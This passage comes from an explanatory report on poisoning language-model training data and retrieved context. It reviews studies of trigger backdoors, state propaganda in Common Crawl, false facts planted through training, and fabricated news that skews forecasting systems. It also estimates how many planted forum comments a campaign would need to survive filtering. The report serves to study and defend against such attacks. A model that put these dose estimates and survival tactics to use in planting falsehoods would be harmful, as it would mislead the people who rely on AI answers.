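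The figure of 250 documents also does not hold for every trigger attack. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether the attacks survive the later training that a commercial assistant goes through. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch languages, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a more complex attack using 250 documents never succeeded after later training. These tests used models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with one run each.

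### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose and train on the result. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They inserted four kinds of attack into documents that had already passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The belief-changing claims, which said that one company or product was better than a rival, survived paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini in 65.3% of 300 documents. The less natural attacks nearly all disappeared. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and text designed to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. In the examples meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%, although the harmful content survived in 70%. A paraphrase is supposed to keep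 the meaning and drop odd strings of characters, and GPT-4o-mini usually kept the false claims as part of the meaning.

Rewriting would therefore break most of the trigger attacks that the 250 figure is based on, but leave about two-thirds of the claims in place. If a developer trained only on the rewritten pages, the inclusion rate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%, and someone would need around 285,000 attempts instead of 190,000 to have 250 comments survive.

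Rewriting could even make a false date more harmful, because a thread that reads like an encyclopaedia is harder for a model to tell apart from the reference works that give 1847. No published study seems to have tested this. The rewriting test also used opinions, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault, and the prompt did not ask GPT-4o-mini to correct errors. A stronger model told to check dates might do better.

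### Real propaganda in Common Crawl

HalfLife's comments were simulated, so published propaganda provides a useful comparison for the estimate. In April 2026, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for material from several state-linked operations. The English-language Pravda site had 37 articles there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these had been in a single month's archive, they would have made up about 2 in every 100,000 pages.

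In the audit's memorisation test, Llama 3.1 405B completed one article almost word for word, a January 2023 piece from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times before the model's cutoff. Reliable Russian News, the fake news site that left no trace in the model, had nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab plausibly attributes the difference in part to how often the crawler captured the RT article. But other websites also copy RT's articles, and one reproduced article isn't enough to tell which copy the model learned from.

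Page design also affected what survived. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its pages to load their text through JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the text, much as it did with adverts. Press releases on the network's sites were in plain HTML, and the model could reproduce one of them almost verbatim.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is a fair reading of the evidence on the RT article and Llama 3.1, but it isn't established for Pravda, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's cutoff and the audit tested no later model. The claim that Pravda will "almost certainly" skew future answers is a prediction.

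A page's presence in Common Crawl does not show that any commercial model trained on it. The developer may have skipped that month's archive, blocked the site or removed the page as a duplicate. Even a model that can recite an article may not repeat its claims when a user asks about the subject.

Counting pages by web address can give a total that is too high or too low. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched Common Crawl for hundreds of Pravda-related domains and found nearly 2 million documents in 2024 alone. But the count goes back to 2013, long before the present network existed, and about two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which ordinary newspapers have Pravda in their names. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

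A search by address can also miss copies. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for the wording of Chinese state-coordinated news in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. They matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion, and only 12% of these came from known government or news sites. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. A small fraction of a corpus can thus be a large fraction of what it contains on one subject. (State-coordinated news is not necessarily false, so these are figures for how such text spreads, not for how much falsehood a corpus contains.)

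The same study has some of the best evidence about commercial models. The researchers gave several of them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state-coordinated articles. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from Chinese web text. The models had probably seen the phrases in training, but the test can't show which documents contained the phrases or how many of those documents the developers used.

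### What the estimate leaves out

HalfLife follows comments through one public archive and one public pipeline. It doesn't cover sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, and when accurate sites do this, inaccurate sites make up more of what remains. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured such a shift among state media in FineWeb, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. State-controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump after 2024 came mainly from independent outlets opting out of crawlers.

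All state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of the corpus over the same period, so the controlled outlets did not come to dominate the English web. The 93% figure depends on classifying outlets by their 2025 status; with 2022 labels it is 82%. The result still matters for any false claim that competes with journalism. If the sites that give the correct date, 1847, block crawlers and the forums that give 1874 don't, the false date becomes more common in the corpus relative to the correct one, even if no one posts it again.

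Licensed data could make a post more likely to reach a model than HalfLife suggests. Reddit's agreements with OpenAI and Google give those companies posts without relying on Common Crawl, and a licensed feed may arrive as clean text, with no page layout to strip away. The 3.4% and 71.9% would then not apply. The companies have not disclosed what they do with the posts next. They could discard unpopular threads or train on nearly everything, so outside researchers can't estimate how many licensed posts survive into training data.

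Filters vary widely even among developers who describe them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) documents steps to remove Russian state propaganda, which its developers believed nobody had done before when training a language model. Duplicate removal also varies. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, and Li and colleagues calculate that removing them between crawls too would reduce their 118 million state media articles to 58 million. A comment that stays online can appear several times in such a corpus. The figure for a commercial model could therefore be higher or lower than 0.13%.

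The estimate also comes from a pipeline that keeps English pages. Graf and colleagues warn that planted comments could more easily saturate smaller languages, which have much less text to dilute them, but they did not estimate an inclusion rate for any of these languages. In the multilingual version of FineWeb, state media supply 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones.

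## Testing what repeated false text does during training

If a few hundred comments that give 1874 get past a developer's filters, their effect on the model's answer depends on how far each comment moves the weights and how far accurate pages move them back.

### How repetition adds up

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a small batch of passages. One post barely changes the weights, but posts that make the same claim push them in roughly the same direction, even when the wording differs, so their effects accumulate.

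The arithmetic is easiest to follow if only the two years are possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability of 1874, and let the margin be the score for 1874 minus the score for 1847. With the loss described earlier, a post that gives 1874 raises the margin by $s(1-p)$, where $s$ is the step size, and a page that gives 1847 lowers it by $sp$. If a share $q$ of the passages give 1874, the average change per passage is

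$$s\,[q(1-p) - (1-q)p] = s(q-p).$$

The probability of 1874 therefore settles at $q$, which is why it matched the dates' frequencies in the earlier example. At first, false posts change the model more than accurate pages do, because it already assigns the accurate date a high probability and another accurate page changes that little. When the probability of 1874 is 0.14, a false post moves the margin about six times as far as an accurate page moves it back.

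A tester who checks only which year the model prefers can miss the change for a long time. Suppose the margin starts at −10, the step size is 0.1 and every new post gives 1874. After 50 posts, the margin has moved halfway to zero, but the probability of 1874 is still below 1%. It reaches 50% after about 110 posts, which is when the model's preferred year switches.

In a real network, answers about many facts depend on the same weights, rather than each fact having a separate margin, so training on text about the lighthouse can change answers about something else.

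### Varying the share of false statements

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied $q$ directly. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. For each fact, GPT-5 suggested a plausible false answer, which the researchers checked. For example, the false answer for the year the First World War ended was 1922 instead of 1918. Each passage stated either the true or the false answer in the style of an encyclopaedia, a news story, an academic paper, a social media post or a forum thread. In separate runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages stated the false answer.

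The researchers then asked the models the questions in several formats and classified each reply as correct, false (matching the injected answer) or ambiguous.

| Share of training statements that were false | Replies that gave the injected answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% and 100% | over 55%, and about 64% at most |

Churina and colleagues report in their abstract that ratios of 50–100% flipped over 55% of responses, but their detailed results support that figure only at 90% and 100%.

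Ambiguous replies stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the injected answers mostly replaced correct ones and did not make the models vaguer. If about 30% of replies were ambiguous, the injected answer made up about 7–13% of the rest at the 10% ratio, 39–47% at the 50% ratio and 79–91% at the two highest ratios. Among these unambiguous replies, the models gave the false answer nearly as often as they had seen it in training, much as the formula predicts.

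The flips were abrupt. Preferences barely changed over many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), then switched quickly. Churina and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, below which the false association stays latent. The lighthouse arithmetic suggests a simpler possibility. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the facts for which the injected answer was now the more likely one. Even if the margin between the two answers changes steadily, a fact enters that count only when its margin crosses zero, so the preference appears to flip suddenly. Plotting the average margin at every checkpoint would help tell the two explanations apart.

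When every passage was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages a step, that is about 4,000 passages, or 77 per fact if they were spread evenly. (The researchers equate this with 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow up to 1,024 tokens a step, so the true figure could be as high as a million.)

Larger models were no more resistant to the false text, and the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest flip rate. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, perhaps because the new text was so one-sided that it no longer mattered how often the correct fact had appeared in earlier training.

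The researchers looked for the source of the change in the models' layers, the successive stages of calculation between the prompt and the final scores. The preference for injected answers appeared mainly in the last layers. Copying a clean model's internal state into the falsely trained model at one of those layers restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked less well when the model strongly preferred the falsehood.

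Damage from the training itself complicates these results. When the researchers asked the models to justify their false answers, copies saved during the first 300 steps gave coherent but false explanations. After 1,000 steps, the models still gave false answers, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, also fell sharply. They fell only slightly in a control run without false statements, so the false statements contributed to the drop. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, were mostly stable, so a developer relying on it might have missed these problems. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on a logic test. The models also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, but more of their replies were ambiguous than in English.

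### Could the open web reach such ratios?

The ratios in *Layer of Truth* are shares of the statements about particular facts, not shares of all text. No forum campaign could produce 50% of all text, but a few dozen posts could reach that ratio on a subject as obscure as Carrow Point. Even a large campaign would struggle to reach 10% on a subject as well documented as the end of the First World War.

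The experiment was also unrealistic because almost all the training text was about the lighthouse. In a commercial training run, millions of unrelated passages would separate one post about it from the next.

In a companion to their experiments on capitals, Tian and Rizoiu compared the effects of true and false statements more explicitly. They kept 465 true statements about each target country in the training text and added between 100 and 1,000 false ones. As the false statements' share of everything said about the country's capital rose from 18% to 68%, Qwen2.5-0.5B's average answer preference for the false capital rose from 17% to 61%, while the truthful controls stayed between 5% and 9%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the preference was 43% with 500 false statements (a share of 52%) and 57% with 1,000.

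In both studies, the share of false statements about a fact predicted the result fairly well. This pattern may not hold for a commercial model, because both studies used small models and narrow collections of text, and the sentences about capitals followed only five templates.

In a separate run that bears more directly on confidence, Tian and Rizoiu spread 999 false statements over the target countries and then asked both models 55 questions. Neither model gave a false capital, but the false text raised their confidence in the false answers, measured by the probability of each answer's first token. That probability averaged 12.79% in the smaller model, against 0.66% after truthful training, and 13.53% in the larger one, against 0.005%.

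### Small amounts in pretraining from scratch

Continuing the training of a finished model may exaggerate the effect of new text, since the model sees that text last. To avoid this, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens and was inserted at random positions.

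Three of their four attacks used a hidden trigger. The other planted conversations in which an assistant always took the same side in a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 were factual, in which the assistant always favoured the wrong answer. The researchers then put the models through instruction tuning and preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between replies. The tuned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for facts as well as products. One 7-billion-parameter model produced the false claim that California is larger than Texas, with a made-up area for each.

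A dose of 0.1% is 100 million tokens. If these were divided evenly among the 100 comparisons, each received about a million tokens, as much text as 20,000 forum comments of 50 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues also reported that an attack could persist at 0.001%, but that attack used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish. They did not test the false comparisons at doses below 0.1%.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the paper that introduced HalfLife, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. In each run, the planted text promoted one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. It came from 40 short exchanges, repeated as often as needed to reach the chosen percentage.

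They tested the models on 20 new exchanges about the same two companies, comparing the probability of each favourable reply with the probability of the same reply with the names swapped. Clean models gave the version favouring the promoted company the higher probability 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.01% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after instruction tuning | Share of the 0.1% effect left |
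|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models look more sensitive to the lowest dose, but they were also trained on more text, because every model got about 40 tokens per parameter. The 0.001% dose was about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The difference between sizes shrinks when the models get similar amounts of planted text. The 65-million-parameter model moved 9.5 points after about 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model moved 11.1 points after about 284,000. The amount of planted text may therefore matter more than its percentage, as with hidden triggers.

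Instruction tuning on data with no planted text removed most of the effect in the larger models, but it removed a smaller share at the lower doses. In the largest model, 2.3 of the original 11.2 points (about 21%) remained at a dose of 0.001%, compared with 14% at the highest dose.

Most of these results come from planted text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried text without speaker labels, which is closer to ordinary forum writing. Before tuning, this text worked almost as well as the conversations. After tuning, its effect in the two largest models was +0.1 and −0.3 points, effectively zero. Part of that drop may come from the test, because the researchers questioned the untuned models in the same layout as the planted text and the tuned models in a chat layout. The preference could still be in the weights but not appear in chat.

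It isn't clear that larger models are protected in general. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no obvious pattern by size. A larger dose in Zhang's study can't easily explain the difference from Graf's results, since Graf's largest model was trained on up to 52 million planted tokens about a single pair of companies. The two groups also used different tuning data, which may matter more.

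There is also no correct answer to whether Citroën is better than Renault. Web pages differ on it, so they didn't consistently contradict the planted text. A 20-point shift in a brand comparison doesn't imply a similar shift for a well-documented date.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. In a review with clinicians who didn't know which model had written each passage, the resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors. These models still scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, much as MMLU scores didn't reveal the false claim about the spleen.

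### Real posts about the Australian bushfires

All the false text so far was written for the experiments, but Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that had already spread online. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action over bushfire offences, including cautions, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

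The researchers continued training a small Qwen model on 100 passages containing the false claim, mixed into ordinary background text. (The main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix calls it Qwen2.5-1.5B.) The false passages averaged 45 tokens, about the length of a comment, and made up 1.76% of the training tokens. In one control group, the researchers replaced the false passages with corrected versions, and in another they replaced them with neutral text. They trained three copies in each group, with different random seeds.

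They then asked each copy 12 questions, including requests for a summary, an opinion or a public briefing. None of the questions contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The three copies trained on the false text made the false claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers, while no control copy made it more than once. With only three copies per group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly convincing. Thirteen of the 15 false claims were in answers to questions that did not mention arson. The claim was most common in briefings, where it appeared in seven of nine answers.

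Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the false number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests. Searching the answers for 183 would have missed eight of the assertions.

A follow-up experiment tested the effects of the number and the wording separately. The researchers rewrote the passages to say that either 24 or 183 people had been either charged with lighting fires or arrested for arson. The arrest wording led the model to claim arrests in 58% of answers when the number was 24 and 67% when it was 183. The wording about charges never led to arrest claims. The model had learned the story separately from the number, so even posts with accurate numbers could teach it a misleading account.

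The falsely trained copies also gave the number less often as training went on, but their errors based on it did not decline. In a separate set of questions about how many people police had charged with lighting fires, these copies answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the replies that no longer gave 183 gave 133 instead. The researchers also checked whether each reply fell on the correct side of two thresholds, 50 and 100, and found that wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Some of that rise was not due to the posts, because wrong results also rose with neutral training, from 55 to 68.

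Training on the corrected posts did not prevent errors either. The model gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as many as after the false posts (17) and far more than after neutral text (2). A model this small apparently learned to report a number without learning the correct one. False posts may therefore not be to blame for every wrong detail.

### How firmly a trained-in claim holds

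A model may repeat a falsehood when asked directly but drop it when someone objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this in a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a copy of the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from invented recent events to claims that contradict textbook physics.

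The model relied on the plausible claims when it wrote code or estimated quantities, even when the task didn't mention them. It usually continued to treat them as true after a warning that its training had included something false. It also did so through four rounds of debate with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out the contradictions. When the same claims appeared only in the prompt, the model often abandoned them when challenged in these ways.

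The model's answers were less consistent across different kinds of questions when a false claim contradicted basic knowledge. One version had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the correct square. It applied this false law to physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage.

The researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce its acceptance of the claims, and when the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. Many current assistants also reason before answering, and this result is a reason not to assume that doing so will lead them to reject a false claim. But 1,200 tokens is short by current standards, and the model could consult only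 its own altered knowledge.

The best predictor of whether a model accepted a false claim was the probability it gave the claim before training, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.64 across the researchers' tests. A wrong date for an obscure lighthouse would probably be accepted, because it contradicts nothing else the model has learned. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible had little effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

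These documents exposed the models to the false claims far more strongly than most forum campaigns could. They averaged about 500 tokens and told a consistent story, and no accurate documents were written to contradict them. Even so, the models typically began to accept a false claim only after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about it, or 1 to 5 million tokens. This training also came after the models' instruction tuning. Slocum and colleagues therefore show how firmly a claim can hold once it is in a finished assistant, whereas Graf and colleagues show how much of a preference is lost during the training that produces one.

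Training on unrelated text afterwards doesn't reliably remove a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B further training on geography statements that left out the target countries, and it then gave a false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. After the same amount of training on the true capitals, the model preferred the true answer in 163 of 165 comparisons. Further training on the truth can correct a direct answer without a full retrain, but repairing everything that depends on the fact is harder. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training, correction restored the model's preference for the true capitals but left it near chance at the Guess the Capital card game.

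### What small open models can show about current assistants

The experiments differ so much in dose and design that their percentages can't be averaged. The table compares the main ones.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | False text | Competing true text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5–7 billion | 10–100% of statements about 52 facts | The remaining statements | Written replies | 5–9% false at the lowest ratio, over 55% at the two highest |
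| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 100–1,000 statements per country | 465 statements per country | Answer preference | 17–61% for the false capital in the smaller model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–7 billion | 0.1% of tokens, on 100 comparisons | Whatever the web text contained | Likelier of two replies | Bias remained after tuning |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million–1.3 billion | 0.001–0.1% of tokens, on one comparison | Whatever the web text contained | Likelier of two replies | 3–21 points before tuning, 1–7 after |
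| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 1.5 billion | 100 passages, 1.76% of tokens | Passages on related police action | Written answers | 15 of 36 asserted arson arrests |
| Slocum and colleagues | Mainly 70 billion | 40,000 documents per claim | None added | Answers, tasks and debates | Plausible claims held under challenge |

Researchers can train two copies of an open model on data that differs only in the false text, then inspect each copy's probabilities. This comparison gives good evidence about cause and effect, but outsiders can't run it on a commercial assistant. Commercial models also learn by predicting the next token, so there is no obvious reason they would be completely unaffected by repeated falsehoods.

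It is unclear how many false posts it would take to affect a commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the percentage of training text that is false, the lowest dose in Graf's experiments, 0.001%, would be 100 million tokens, or 2 million comments of 50 tokens each. If it depends on the absolute amount, the 26,000 tokens that moved the smallest model by 3 points would be about 520 comments. If it depends on the share of statements about the fact that are false, as the capital experiments suggest, the number of posts would vary with how many accurate pages exist and could be a few dozen for Carrow Point. No experiment has tested these possibilities against each other for a factual claim at anything near commercial scale.

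Model size is also a poor basis for extrapolation. Larger models gave slightly more false answers in *Layer of Truth* and lost more of the planted preference after tuning in Graf's runs. Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims held up at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones. The later stages of training are also much longer for commercial assistants than for any of these models, and include training to reason and use tools. Those stages could suppress a false answer, or leave it in place because no training example concerned it.

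The experiments show that repeated false text can make a wrong answer more probable. They measured token probabilities, preferences between two answers and what the models wrote, but not calibration or stated confidence, so they did not test whether an assistant that had learned the wrong date would also claim to be 90% sure of it.

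## Testing repetition against source credibility in the prompt

A search about the Carrow Point light might return a harbour authority's page that gives 1847 and a forum thread that gives 1874 six times. If both are in the prompt, the model's answer could depend on who makes each claim, how many people make it, or how often the text appears. These factors usually vary together on the web, because a claim that appears six times tends to come from several people. To separate them, testers have to write the prompt themselves and change one factor at a time.

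In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran this test on 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They started from records of 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and made altered copies that each changed one detail, such as a date of birth. Pairing originals with copies gave them 7,440 conflicts. Because the entities are fictional, there were no right answers for the models to learn in training. The results therefore apply much better to a data void like Carrow Point than to a well-documented fact like the capital of France.

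The prompt showed the two records as plain tables, so that differences in writing quality couldn't affect the answer, and then asked a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. In most of the tests, a line above each table named its source. The sources, also fictional, were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. The researchers read each model's token probabilities for the two answer letters, without having it generate text, and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They also ran every conflict in both orders, because many of the models strongly favoured one table based on its position alone.

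Their source preference score is the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names the sources:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}),$$

averaged over all the conflicts. Suppose a model gives 1847 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 60% when the table with 1847 comes from the harbour authority and the table with 1874 comes from a forum user. The score is then 10 points in favour of the authority. The subtraction removes any leaning towards one of the dates that has nothing to do with the sources.

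### Which sources the models favoured

All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one whose table stated that no source was available. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID to check whether a big number was enough by itself. The age, gender and academic title of a named individual made little difference.

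When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models stated the same preference their answers had revealed, but more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. A tester who wants to know whether an assistant will discount forum posts should therefore give it conflicting claims to resolve and not rely on its stated opinion of forums.

When two equally plausible tables have no sources, the sensible answer is that nobody can tell which is right. When the researchers added that answer as an option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and three of those gave it 1% or less. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59%. Naming the sources changed these figures only slightly for most models, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order.

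The models tended to favor a registry over an anonymous account as a source for a date of birth, and they ranked forum posts near the bottom.

### Repeating a claim without adding a source

The next tests compared a table from a government source, the most favoured kind, with one from social media, the least favoured, and gave the social media side extra support in different ways. For each kind of support, the researchers report a gap, which is the difference between the score with that support and the score when each side has one table. In the lighthouse example, if a second copy of the forum user's table cut the probability of 1847 from 60% to 30%, the score would go from 10 points in the authority's favour to 20 points against it, and the gap would be 30 points.

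| Support for the claim from social media | Average gap (points) | Claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 | Social media, in all 13 models |
| One table naming both users as its source | 6.17 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | Social media, in all 13 models |

The last row separates the effect of repetition from the effect of a majority. A second table from the same user added no new source or information, yet it moved the models almost as far as a table from a second user did. Naming two users above a single table added a source but moved the models only about 6 points. Most of the models' apparent deference to a majority is therefore a response to repeated text.

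Repetition outweighed source credibility in Google's Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. When each table appeared once, Gemma favoured the government over the social media user by only 3.4 points. Repeating the user's table shifted its preference by 33.2 points, which would leave it favouring the user by about 30. Gemma also favoured a government table over a single unsourced one by 29.6 points, but repeating the unsourced table shifted its preference by 45.9 points, which would leave it favouring the unsourced claim by about 16. Most of the other models also switched to the unsourced claim when it appeared twice.

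Source credibility still offset part of the effect of repetition, which was stronger when neither side had a source. Instructing the models to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition also helped, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking.

These results probably overstate the effect forum posts would have in a real search. The repeated tables were identical, and search software can drop exact duplicates before they reach the model. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that duplicates are much harder to identify in realistic collections, where people word the same claim differently. They tested only one extra copy, so their study doesn't show what more copies would add, or whether models treat a reworded post as a repeat. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and all of them are now at least a year and a half old. A current assistant,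 given time to reason, might plausibly notice that one user had posted the same thing twice.

### Fabricated news and the probability of real events

The tests on tables measured which claim a model preferred, but not whether its confidence was justified. Measuring that requires questions with known answers. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections, company failures and football results. All the questions had since been resolved, only 15% of them as yes. The researchers gave the questions to forecasting systems that read the news, and added fabricated articles to the archive the systems searched. The archive was their own copy of 17.4 million real articles from Common Crawl, and they published none of the fabricated articles on the web.

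The study tested three systems built on two small models. Two systems used Qwen2.5-7B, one in a standard version and the other in a cautious version with a stricter relevance filter and instructions to respect base rates (how often such events happen in general). The third used Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama. Each system wrote search queries, fetched the 20 closest articles from the 60 days before the forecast date, rated them for relevance and summarised the best ones. It then produced five forecasts and took the median.

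Adding any article on a topic might change a forecast, whatever the article claims. To check for this, the researchers also tested five fabricated articles per question that gave equal weight to both outcomes. The table compares these balanced articles with five one-sided articles per question, all supporting yes. The Brier score is the squared-error measure described earlier, and lower is better.

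| System | Average forecast without added articles | Shift with balanced articles | Shift with one-sided articles | Brier score: none → balanced → one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen | 0.49 | +0.036 | +0.215 | 0.250 → 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Cautious Qwen | 0.39 | +0.070 | +0.290 | 0.184 → 0.227 → 0.432 |
| Hermes | 0.48 | +0.029 | +0.157 | 0.226 → 0.252 → 0.367 |

Five one-sided articles raised the probability of yes by 0.13 to 0.22 after the placebo effect was subtracted. The increase was far larger in the worst cases. When asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, a system answered 0.15 without the added articles and 0.95 with them. Tether did not become insolvent. In such cases, the system's written reasoning described the fabricated reports as recent confirmed developments and explicitly set aside the base rate.

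More articles had more effect, but with diminishing returns. In the standard Qwen system, one article raised the forecast by 0.13 on average, five by 0.215 and ten by 0.27. Lu and Zhang emphasise that a single article pushed the forecast above 0.5 on 56% of the questions where it had been below. But five balanced articles did the same on 30% of such questions, and about 12% of forecasts crossed 0.5 when the researchers reran the system with a different random seed. Since the average forecast was already 0.49, many forecasts probably needed only a small increase to cross 0.5. The average shifts are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than the crossings.

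The shift was largest, at 0.39, when fabricated articles made up at least three-quarters of the documents the system kept, and close to zero when the search found no fabricated articles. Questions weren't assigned to these groups at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions. For example, the model may also have less prior knowledge of a topic with little genuine coverage.

#### The effect on calibration

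The study gives ECE, the binned calibration measure from earlier, only for the systems without added articles, but the published averages allow a minimum to be worked out for the rest. Applied to the probability of yes, ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the overall averages, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in an overall average but not in the ECE:

$$ECE \ge |\bar{p} - \bar{y}|,$$

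where $\bar{p}$ is the average forecast and $\bar{y}$ is the share of yes outcomes. The cautious Qwen system started with an average forecast of 0.39, so its ECE had to be at least $0.39 - 0.15 = 0.24$. The reported value is 0.242, almost exactly the minimum, which means that its forecasts were too high nearly throughout.

Five balanced articles raised the average forecast to 0.46 and the minimum ECE to 0.31. Five one-sided articles raised them to 0.68 and 0.53. With the one-sided articles, the system gave an average probability of about two in three to a set of events, fewer than one in six of which happened. This is the most direct evidence so far that false text can damage calibration as well as accuracy, although it concerns forecasts rather than facts a model could have known.

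Fabricated articles supporting "no" had the opposite effect, improving the standard system's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. Most of the questions resolved as "no", and the system had overestimated the chance of "yes", so the fabricated news often moved its predictions closer to the truth. A better score after exposure therefore doesn't show that a system has resisted false text.

The systems were poor forecasters to begin with. Answering every question with the base rate, 0.15, would have given a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of them. The standard Qwen system scored better without the news (0.159) than with it (0.250), because it tended to treat coverage of a possible event as a sign that the event would happen. A stronger model might not make this mistake, and the researchers say larger models may be more sceptical.

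The cautious system's safeguards didn't protect it either. Its strict filter removed genuine articles at a higher rate than fabricated ones, so 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were fabricated, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the standard system. The two systems also had different instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference in the shifts. Still, the result suggests that a search assistant that keeps only the most relevant pages may end up with a larger share of pages written to match the question.

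#### Why publisher names made no difference

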